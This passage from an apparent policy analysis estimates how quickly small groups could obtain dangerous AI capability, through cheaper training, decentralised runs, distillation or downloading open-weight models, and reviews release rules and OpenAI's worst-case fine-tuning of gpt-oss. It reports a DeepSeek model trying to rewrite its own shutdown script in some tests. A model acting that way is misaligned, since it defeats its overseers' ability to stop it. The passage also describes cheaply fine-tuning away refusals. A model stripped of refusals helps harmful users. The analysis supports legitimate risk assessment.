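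Part of the disagreement is about what performance means. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict the next word in standard collections of text, using results from 2012 to 2023. That mainly measures pre-training. Later training can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without making it much better at predicting text, so a measure based on difficult tasks will show faster gains.

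MIRI's figure also measures something different. A company at the frontier has to discover methods that work, while a company catching up can read about them, hire people who know them, or distil a stronger model whose cost doesn't appear in its own computing bill. Catching up should therefore be cheaper than the original discovery, and it's the more relevant comparison for small actors, who would almost always be copying something that exists.

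The high figures may overstate the gain, though, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can match it on a popular test and still be worse at unfamiliar problems. Someone trying to make a weapon needs help with whatever goes wrong in their particular laboratory, and no public test is a good measure of that kind of help.

Poor data widen the range further. These estimates compare the computing that went into an old model and a newer one of equal ability. Epoch's plausible values for Claude Opus 4 differ by a factor of four. If the values for both models are that uncertain, the result could be off by more than a factor of ten.

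### How long a small group would have to wait

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs *C* today, and that the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ. A group with a budget of *B* can afford it when that equals *B*, so

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a *C* of $1 billion, which is about what it would cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's run. With a budget of $1 million, the group waits 6.3 years if *r* is 3, but only 1.7 years if *r* is 60. The table adds two other budgets: Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million, and the $50,000 that few European terrorist plots have exceeded.

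| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Wait with $69 million | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 years | 6.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.0 year | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

A poorer group waits longer, but not proportionally longer. With *r* at 6, a group with a twentieth of the money waits only 1.7 years more, which weakens any policy that relies on terrorists being poor. Such a policy would work much better if *r* were 1, the bottom of Epoch's 1-to-50 range, because the cost would never fall and the group would wait forever. That seems unlikely given how much cheaper old capabilities have already become.

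The three estimates count only improvements in training methods. If chips also give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, an *r* of 3 becomes 4.2, and the wait for an actor with $1 million falls from 6.3 years to 4.8. If *r* is 60, better chips shorten the wait only slightly.

The formula can also show both of the effects Pilz and colleagues describe. If the leaders spend 2.4 times as much on their largest run each year and *r* is 6, the group with $1 million waits 3.9 years for today's frontier capability. Next year's frontier capability costs $2.4 billion to reach, and the group gets it 4.3 years after it first appears. The group's lag behind the leaders therefore grows by about six months every year.

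### What the formula leaves out

The group's budget has to cover more than one successful run. If the group has to do as much experimenting as OpenAI, its total cost is about ten times that of the final run, which adds 2.1 years to the wait when *r* is 3 and about seven months when *r* is 60. A group that copies a published recipe would need less experimenting, but its first attempt might fail. To afford a second, it would have to wait for the cost to halve again, which takes about five months when *r* is 6.

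Staff are harder to fit into the budget, because engineers don't get six times cheaper every year. If five engineers cost the group $600,000 of its $1 million, $400,000 is left for computing, and with *r* at 6 the wait rises from 3.9 years to 4.4. If they cost the whole million, the group can never train the model, however efficient training becomes. Even a group with enough money may struggle to hire, because people who can train large models have well-paid legal work available. Volunteers who already have the skills would avoid this cost, which is one reason a scattered developer network is more likely than a terrorist cell to train its own model.

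A lack of data can also hold a group back, as Pilz and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper. Text from the internet is easy to collect, but good examples of expert reasoning are expensive. Distillation avoids much of this expense. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A small group could try this on a smaller scale, at least until the provider noticed.

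The formula also assumes that anyone with enough money can get the chips. At Denain and Wu's prices, $1 million rents 1,000 chips for two to four weeks. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a group of ten people would still have to find a company willing to rent it 1,000 connected chips at once, and that company would know who was paying and could ask what the chips were for.

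Most of these omissions lengthen the wait. Even without them, a group with $1 million would have to wait 1.7 years at the fastest rate in the table, while Epoch's October 2026 comparison found the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

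## What small groups have trained by themselves

A small group can train a model over the internet, using chips that sit in many places and belong to many people, so it doesn't have to persuade one company to rent it 1,000 connected chips. Several start-ups have trained models this way. The best of these models so far is about as good as one that Meta released in 2023.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines *decentralised training* as training on chips contributed by a community, with no central body coordinating the run. In *distributed training*, one company spreads a run over several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A scattered network of developers has no data centres, so it can use only decentralised training. No network has yet removed central control completely.

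### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary pre-training, many copies of the model train in parallel on different text. After each small batch, every copy computes a change to its weights, and the copies average these changes before continuing so that they don't drift apart. Chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's 2025 news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

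Each copy has to share one number for every weight in the model, so an exchange takes roughly

time = 2 × number of weights × bits per number ÷ connection speed

The calculation includes a factor of 2 because each machine both sends and receives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies it to DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. One exchange would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed to train V3 would take about 5,000 years. At the same upload speed, only a model with fewer than about 600 million weights could finish each exchange within ten minutes.

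Data centres avoid slow connections by using special cabling, which carries hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens between servers. They also control their machines, which matters because one failed machine can halt an ordinary training run. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Agora*, a technical report from the start-up Pluralis (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers' computers drop out far more often.

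### Sending less data

One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change. In tests, exchanging updates once every 500 steps cut traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality.

Compressing the updates also reduces traffic. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined both ideas to train a model of the same name with 72 billion weights. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since participants sent updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell about 4,400-fold. Each machine also stored the changes it left out and added them to the next round,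 so small changes weren't lost.

The participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, reached 82%.

Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet links and assume downloads of at most 500 megabits a second, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. With 20 participants, each one has to download almost 40 gigabytes a round, which would take ten minutes at that speed. To finish in the 70 seconds they give, each would need a connection nearly ten times as fast, which few homes have.

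Pluralis uses a method better suited to home computers. It cuts the model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine holds one part and passes its results to the next. A home graphics card can therefore help train a model too big for its memory. Avraham and colleagues compressed the results passed between machines 100-fold. The method gets easier as models grow, because the computation grows faster than the data the machines must pass on.

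All of these methods waste some computing. Pluralis got about 63% as much training out of each unit of chip capacity as a data centre would. With DiLoCo, the updates become less useful as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the computing, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing for the same result.

### The runs so far

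*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on preventing any one participant from obtaining jointly trained weights, describes an early success. Volunteers with consumer hardware finished a training run in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Later runs were much larger.

A rough rule for the computing used to train a model is FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens, where a *token* is a short piece of text. Training takes about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out the corrections to the weights. For INTELLECT-1, the rule gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure. The table uses the rule for Consilience and Covenant-72B, but the figure for Pluralis-8B is the company's own measurement. A dash marks a missing figure.

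| Model | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the chips | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, up to 112 data-centre chips | From scratch | Below Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | – | More than 800 machines | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Apparently below QwQ-32B |
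| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | From scratch | Below Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight data-centre chips | From scratch | Near Llama 2 70B (2023) |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer cards, plus Pluralis's own | From scratch | Near a centrally trained reference model |
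| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | – | 48 older chips in five US data centres | From scratch | – |

INTELLECT-2 is the only model in the table that began with another developer's weights. Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B and continued its training with reinforcement learning. Hundreds of machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller set used the scored attempts to adjust the weights. This works over slow connections because the machines generating attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B, though they aren't sure decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect made the successor, INTELLECT-3, by fine-tuning a model in an ordinary centralised setting.

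Lidin and colleagues tested several of the models on seven standard exams. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven, although Consilience had used about three times as much computing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, Consilience scored 24%, about what guessing would score. Nous Research was still working on Consilience, so a later version may be better. Lack of computing probably explains much of INTELLECT-1's weakness, because Epoch AI rates it about level with an Alibaba model trained with a similar amount.

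Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1% on MMLU against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but it scored lower than Llama 2 on five of the seven exams. Covenant's own developers made the comparison, and they admit that it is not fully controlled. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark likened the model to a good one from 2023 or 2024 and called it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

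Covenant-72B also required expensive equipment. Anyone was allowed to take part, but Macrocosmos, a competing developer, estimates in its post *Orion-100B* that the required chips cost each participant about $50 an hour, and concludes that "almost no one can join". At the reported pace the run would have taken about 80 days, so 17 participants would have spent about $1.6 million. Denain and Wu's rental formula gives about $1.1 million for the same computing in a single data centre. Decentralisation therefore probably didn't make the model cheaper, but it let the participants share the cost and avoid renting everything from one provider.

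Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular image of volunteers training a model at home. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. Each needed a consumer graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a decent internet connection. Of 612 would-be contributors, 208 got in. Pluralis had already trained a slightly smaller model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

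Someone who joined the training of Pluralis-8B to get the weights would have left with only part of the model, because no contributor held all of it. Pluralis itself had every part because it ran some of the machines for each one. It also screened every newcomer and could expel anyone by refusing to renew their digital pass. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights for anyone to download.

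Headlines about larger models can mislead, because a model can have many weights and very little training. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on a cryptocurrency site, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. Its 48 Nvidia A100 chips can each do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Even at that rate for 100 days, they would do only about a quarter of the computing used to train Covenant-72B. 0G, a company that claims a decentralised method for training a model with 107 billion weights, says its test was a proof of concept, with 4,000 training steps over a simulated network.

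### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

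It doesn't expect this to happen so soon, mainly because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project ever, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's run. Kryś and colleagues warn that its speed doesn't translate directly to AI training, a very different kind of work. Epoch AI's most generous comparison is with the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. That much could pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Bitcoin pays people to take part, and a training network would have to offer a similar reward.

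The 2026 runs fall short of the twentyfold trend. Starting from the top of Epoch's range, the trend implies a run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026, but the largest run in the table, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10²³. One slow year doesn't end a trend, and somebody may yet finish a much larger run. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, described a plan, not yet carried out, to train a model with a trillion weights on Templar's former network. Trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, a conventional model of that size would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would match the trend.

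Even a network that never catches up could make training harder to police. Kryś and colleagues describe how someone could split a run among several cloud companies so that each part is too small to attract regulators' attention. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and such infrequent traffic would be hard to recognise. A cloud company that asks customers why they need 1,000 chips might not question one who rents only 100. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

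### Learning from a stronger model

A group with few chips can also use distillation, which trains a model on a stronger one's outputs. Microsoft's Phi models are an early example. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, reports that Microsoft trained them partly on textbook-style material written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On standard tests, the Phi models matched or beat models with about twice as many weights. That is a large gain, but test scores can overstate a distilled model's ability, and Microsoft is not a small group.

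Anthropic, a competitor of MiniMax, claims that MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which gives some idea of the scale on which companies collect another model's outputs. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much MiniMax's models improved. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the whole collection would be 13 billion tokens and cost about $130,000, which a criminal gang with some money could afford.

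Covenant AI used roughly 13 billion tokens to turn its model into a chatbot, only about 1% of what it used for pre-training. A dataset of that size can improve a model that already has broad knowledge, but it probably can't produce one from nothing. A small group would therefore need one developer to publish a pre-trained model and another to offer a stronger model to copy. Even Covenant-72B relied a little on other models, because its developers finished pre-training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a fifth of which was synthetic web text.

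Training a model on a stronger model's answers spreads abilities that another developer has paid to build. If the stronger model is hosted, it will refuse many dangerous questions, so the collected answers will be thinnest on the subjects a weapon-maker cares about most, though they would still pass on general skill at chemistry or programming. If the stronger model is open-weight, the group already has it, and distillation only adds a smaller version that runs on cheaper equipment.

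### Terrorists and criminals

No terrorist group or criminal gang carried out any of the runs in the table. The builders are start-ups with investors, and by mid-2025 the six most prominent companies in the field had raised about $145 million between them, according to Kryś and colleagues. This is limited evidence that such groups have not trained capable models, because the table includes only runs that developers chose to announce, and a gang would have no reason to announce one.

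The cost alone wouldn't stop a gang from training a weak model. At Denain and Wu's prices, renting the computing power used to train Pluralis-8B would cost less than $70,000. But the gang would also need people who know how to train a model, and the result would be far worse than what it could download for free. Training a model would make more sense if good ones were no longer available to download. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so.

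## How far released models trail the frontier, and who decides on release

A small group only has to wait for a richer company to publish a capable model it can download. In recent comparisons, downloadable models reached a given ability about three to ten months after hosted models first did.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates start from an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. If the model came out on date *D* with a score of *S*, and the first hosted model to score at least *S* came out on date *T*, then

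lag = *D* − *T*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched that 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The formula gives the age of the hosted model that GLM-5.2 caught up with, not the wait until an open-weight model scores 60. If progress is steady, that wait should be about as long as the lag, but after a sudden jump at the frontier it could be much longer.

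Epoch AI estimates how far released models trail the frontier using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The increase may not mean much, because Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* reports a 90% range of 7 to 11 points for the newer estimate, which only just includes the older one.

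An eight-point gap is also bigger than "four months" suggests. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

The general figure may be too low as well. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for public tests, which would explain the difference. However, the post acknowledges that private tests can make the gap look larger than it is, because testers may use third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host may run a degraded copy of an open-weight model.

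### The lag in hacking

The gap in the abilities that matter most for misuse could differ from the gap on a general score. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates a lag of four to seven months.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed the skill of someone with ten or more years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

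The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led in hacking even when it came out. So the lag of "four to seven months" applies to the best open-weight model, and another strong one can be further behind.

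AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. The networks also had no defenders, so a good score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than their scores.

The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. But in April 2026, two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

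Open-weight models probably hadn't caught up with the April jump by the autumn. In August, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models at hacking. The newest figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In October, Epoch rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, so if Epoch counts from then, the model matched hosted models from around January or February, before the April jump.

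AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and none of these estimates measures help with biological weapons. This gap is serious because defence is harder in biology.

### Months to download, years to train

| How an actor gets a capability that is new at the frontier | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Downloads the best open-weight model, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
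| Downloads the best open-weight model, hacking (AISI, Epoch AI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Downloads a model that fits on a consumer graphics card (Epoch AI) | up to a year |
| Trains its own model with $1 million | 1.7 to 6.3 years |

The training figures come from the waiting-time formula, applied to a capability that initially costs $1 billion to train. At the middle rate of progress, the wait is 3.9 years, seven to twelve times as long as the wait for a downloadable model.

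Rich and poor groups wait equally long before they can download a model. Running the strongest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, but someone with only a good home computer can wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that this wait was a year or less.

Renting a computer that runs the large model also avoids the hardware problem, and it can be cheap. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A gang could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. Each V4-Pro attempt would be more likely to fail, but that matters less to a gang that can try again.

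### A few suppliers, mostly Chinese

The leading open-weight models in these hacking comparisons all came from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American firms such as Meta have also published weights, but none of their models is among the leaders. Alibaba's Qwen models, also Chinese, are among the most downloaded in the world.

These models have become good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its business on. They claim that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but open models have become more useful since then.

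Outsiders have had little evidence about how safe these releases were. SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on Beijing. In the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) argue that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models and warn that this support might not continue. They also doubt that the companies' ways of making money from free models will last.

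### China starts to close the door

By July 2026, seven months after the Stanford warning, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

In October the ministry published a draft export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS analysis from the same month, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

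The ban's scope would depend on how officials apply it. A model that finds security flaws well can help to attack a network or to repair it, so a strict reading might include almost every strong programming model. The motive for the ban may have little to do with terrorists. One analyst told Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

Companies changed their releases before the draft became law. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing suggests the draft influenced them, although Alibaba may also have withheld the weights to earn more by selling access.

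Reducing a model's ability should work better than training it to refuse, because a model that refuses can still have the knowledge in its weights. A developer can leave hacking material out of the training data, so anyone who wants the ability has to add it back. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

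Alibaba still publishes some weights. In early December it released those of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a headline in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A small model is less capable than the flagship, but someone with little money can run it.

### DeepSeek's conditions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide what to release. It will approve the hosted version of a model and the downloadable weights separately, so a model could appear on its website without ever becoming available to download. The company hasn't closed any particular model. DeepSeek writes that "the question is rarely whether to release" but through which channel and on what conditions (translated from Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

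DeepSeek will rate each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still get a high rating in one area. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three levels:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
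- L2: the model is at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading hosted models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval.
- L3: the model matches or beats the leading hosted models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if a written analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve.

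DeepSeek will also turn off its hosted service's filters when it tests every model it plans to publish, since those filters don't come with the weights. About a week earlier, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

The weak point of DeepSeek's risk management policy is that the company's own staff apply it. The committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's departments, including its product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The red lines rest on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had followed its own rules.

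Another problem is that the levels are relative. L3 applies only to a model that matches the leading hosted ones in some area, and the best open-weight models have been months behind in hacking. GLM-5.2 would probably have been L2 for hacking when it came out, if Z.ai had used DeepSeek's levels. The strictest conditions may therefore rarely apply. A model slightly weaker than an already dangerous open-weight model would be L1 however dangerous it was, on the reasoning that publishing it adds little risk. That reasoning is mostly right, but the policy would do more to slow the arrival of new dangerous abilities than to limit the spread of old ones.

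### What American law can and cannot reach

The US government has considerable power over an American company's model before the company publishes the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order stretched the idea of an export, since users of a hosted model never receive the weights, but it showed that a government can get a hosted model shut down everywhere.

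Nobody can do that to a published model. American export rules also generally leave out software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a company that needs a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer might avoid the requirement by publishing them for everyone. The government could write an exception, as it did in 2020 for files that tell a machine how to make a gun. An exception for model weights would probably be challenged in court, where encryption researchers argued with some success in the 1990s that publishing computer code was a form of free speech.

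Khawam concludes that export controls can still help after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are the chips and rented computers that people need to run a large model. Controls on these would mainly limit large-scale use.

The bigger limitation is that the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American licence rule for American weights doesn't bind developers such as Z.ai. Anthropic mentions reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open weights, in a post denying that it ever advocated a ban on open weights. Such a ban would affect firms that obey the law but wouldn't remove criminals' copies.

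Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so its draft export ban could do more than any American rule on weights to keep strong models from small actors, if officials enforce it.

### Will the gap get longer?

*Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), a submission to the US government, suggested that rising costs and growing secrecy might make open-weight models lag further behind the frontier. This hasn't clearly happened. Epoch's general estimate of the lag is one month longer than it was in 2025, while AISI's estimate for hacking is shorter.

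There is now stronger reason to expect released models to fall further behind the frontier, especially in hacking. Chinese developers are deliberately making their models worse at hacking, Alibaba has withheld its flagship, and the draft ban may force others to do the same. The gap in general ability could easily stay at a few months, because a company can remove hacking material from a model and still release one that is excellent at programming.

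Delays at the frontier, however, let followers catch up if they keep working in the meantime. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January.

The gap also depends on the least cautious company. Suppose four companies could publish a model with some dangerous ability 5, 6, 8 and 12 months after the ability first appears at the frontier. If all of them publish, small actors wait 5 months. If only the slowest publishes, they wait 12 months, so the other three add 7 months by holding back. But if the 6-month company also publishes, the wait falls to 6 months, and the other two add only one month by holding back.

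A competitor has a commercial reason to publish a strong model, because businesses that want to run their own copy of one can't use Alibaba's flagship and will look for a company that publishes. If even one competitor published a stronger model, DeepSeek's own unreleased model could drop from L2 to L1 without being changed, and it would no longer need the committee's approval.

After a defection, security teams would still have whatever repairs they had made during the delay. Only a company that has already built a strong model can defect in this way. Such companies are few, and they have offices, owners and revenue, so a government can threaten them in ways that don't work on a terrorist cell. For released weights, the actors worth deterring are therefore mostly these companies rather than small, scattered groups.

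Models that have already been published would stay in circulation even if developers released no more of them. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August 2026, for example, still has it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turn them into attacks that worked after a single click. It did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

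## Experiments on what fine-tuning adds to a released model

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can continue training it. A small group that could never afford pre-training might therefore end up with a more dangerous model than the one the developer tested and published. How likely this is depends on what fine-tuning can do to a finished model.

A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have learned a good deal about them, and people can cheaply fine-tune almost any released model to stop refusing while keeping its other abilities. Copies altered this way are already in circulation. Fine-tuning can also enable a model to do tasks it used to fail, but this is harder because the extra training has to teach something that the developer's much larger effort didn't.

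Test scores can easily confuse removing refusals with adding ability. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 out of 100 dangerous questions but refuses them all, so it scores 0. If it scores 34 after fine-tuning, only four points reflect new ability, because the published model already knew the other 30 answers. The jump from 0 to 34 could make it seem that fine-tuning had made a harmless model dangerous. To measure added ability, a tester has to use a copy that no longer refuses as the baseline.

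The difference also affects whom a government should watch. If fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities the model already has, the developer sets the limit on what it can do when releasing it, and there are few developers. If fine-tuning can add a lot, that limit depends on the skill, data and money of everyone who downloads the model.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

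OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and the ability to collect specialised data. It could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers played this adversary using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

Few small, scattered actors come close to this description. Aum Shinrikyo had the money but no research staff like OpenAI's, and a lone individual has neither. Wallace and colleagues add that some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. If OpenAI couldn't add much ability to its own model, most small actors probably couldn't either, so the experiment gives a rough upper limit on what they could add.

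The main comparison was with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore also be below "High".

### Biology: mostly lost refusals and web browsing

Wallace and colleagues ran four biology tests of their own. One required long written answers about biological threats, and the others covered practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and experiments that had gone wrong. Fine-tuning raised many of the scores substantially.

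On the long-answer test, the published model scored about 0 because it refused the questions, while the fine-tuned model beat the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated human experts would score. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created extra training material for that skill.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from new biotechnology, also ran four of SecureBio's tests together. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, on average. Neither set of tests showed it clearly ahead.

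Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing. Browsing does help a model by letting it use facts it never learned. But people can search the web too, so this part of the improvement probably overstates the uplift, or the help a model gives beyond the tools people already have.

Wallace and colleagues also tried using more compute per answer by having several copies of the model answer the same question and taking the most common reply. This didn't raise the model's score on the practical-knowledge test, the only biology test for which they report trying it. The result doesn't support Ord's worry that extra inference compute could make an older model dangerous, although majority voting is a crude way to use that compute.

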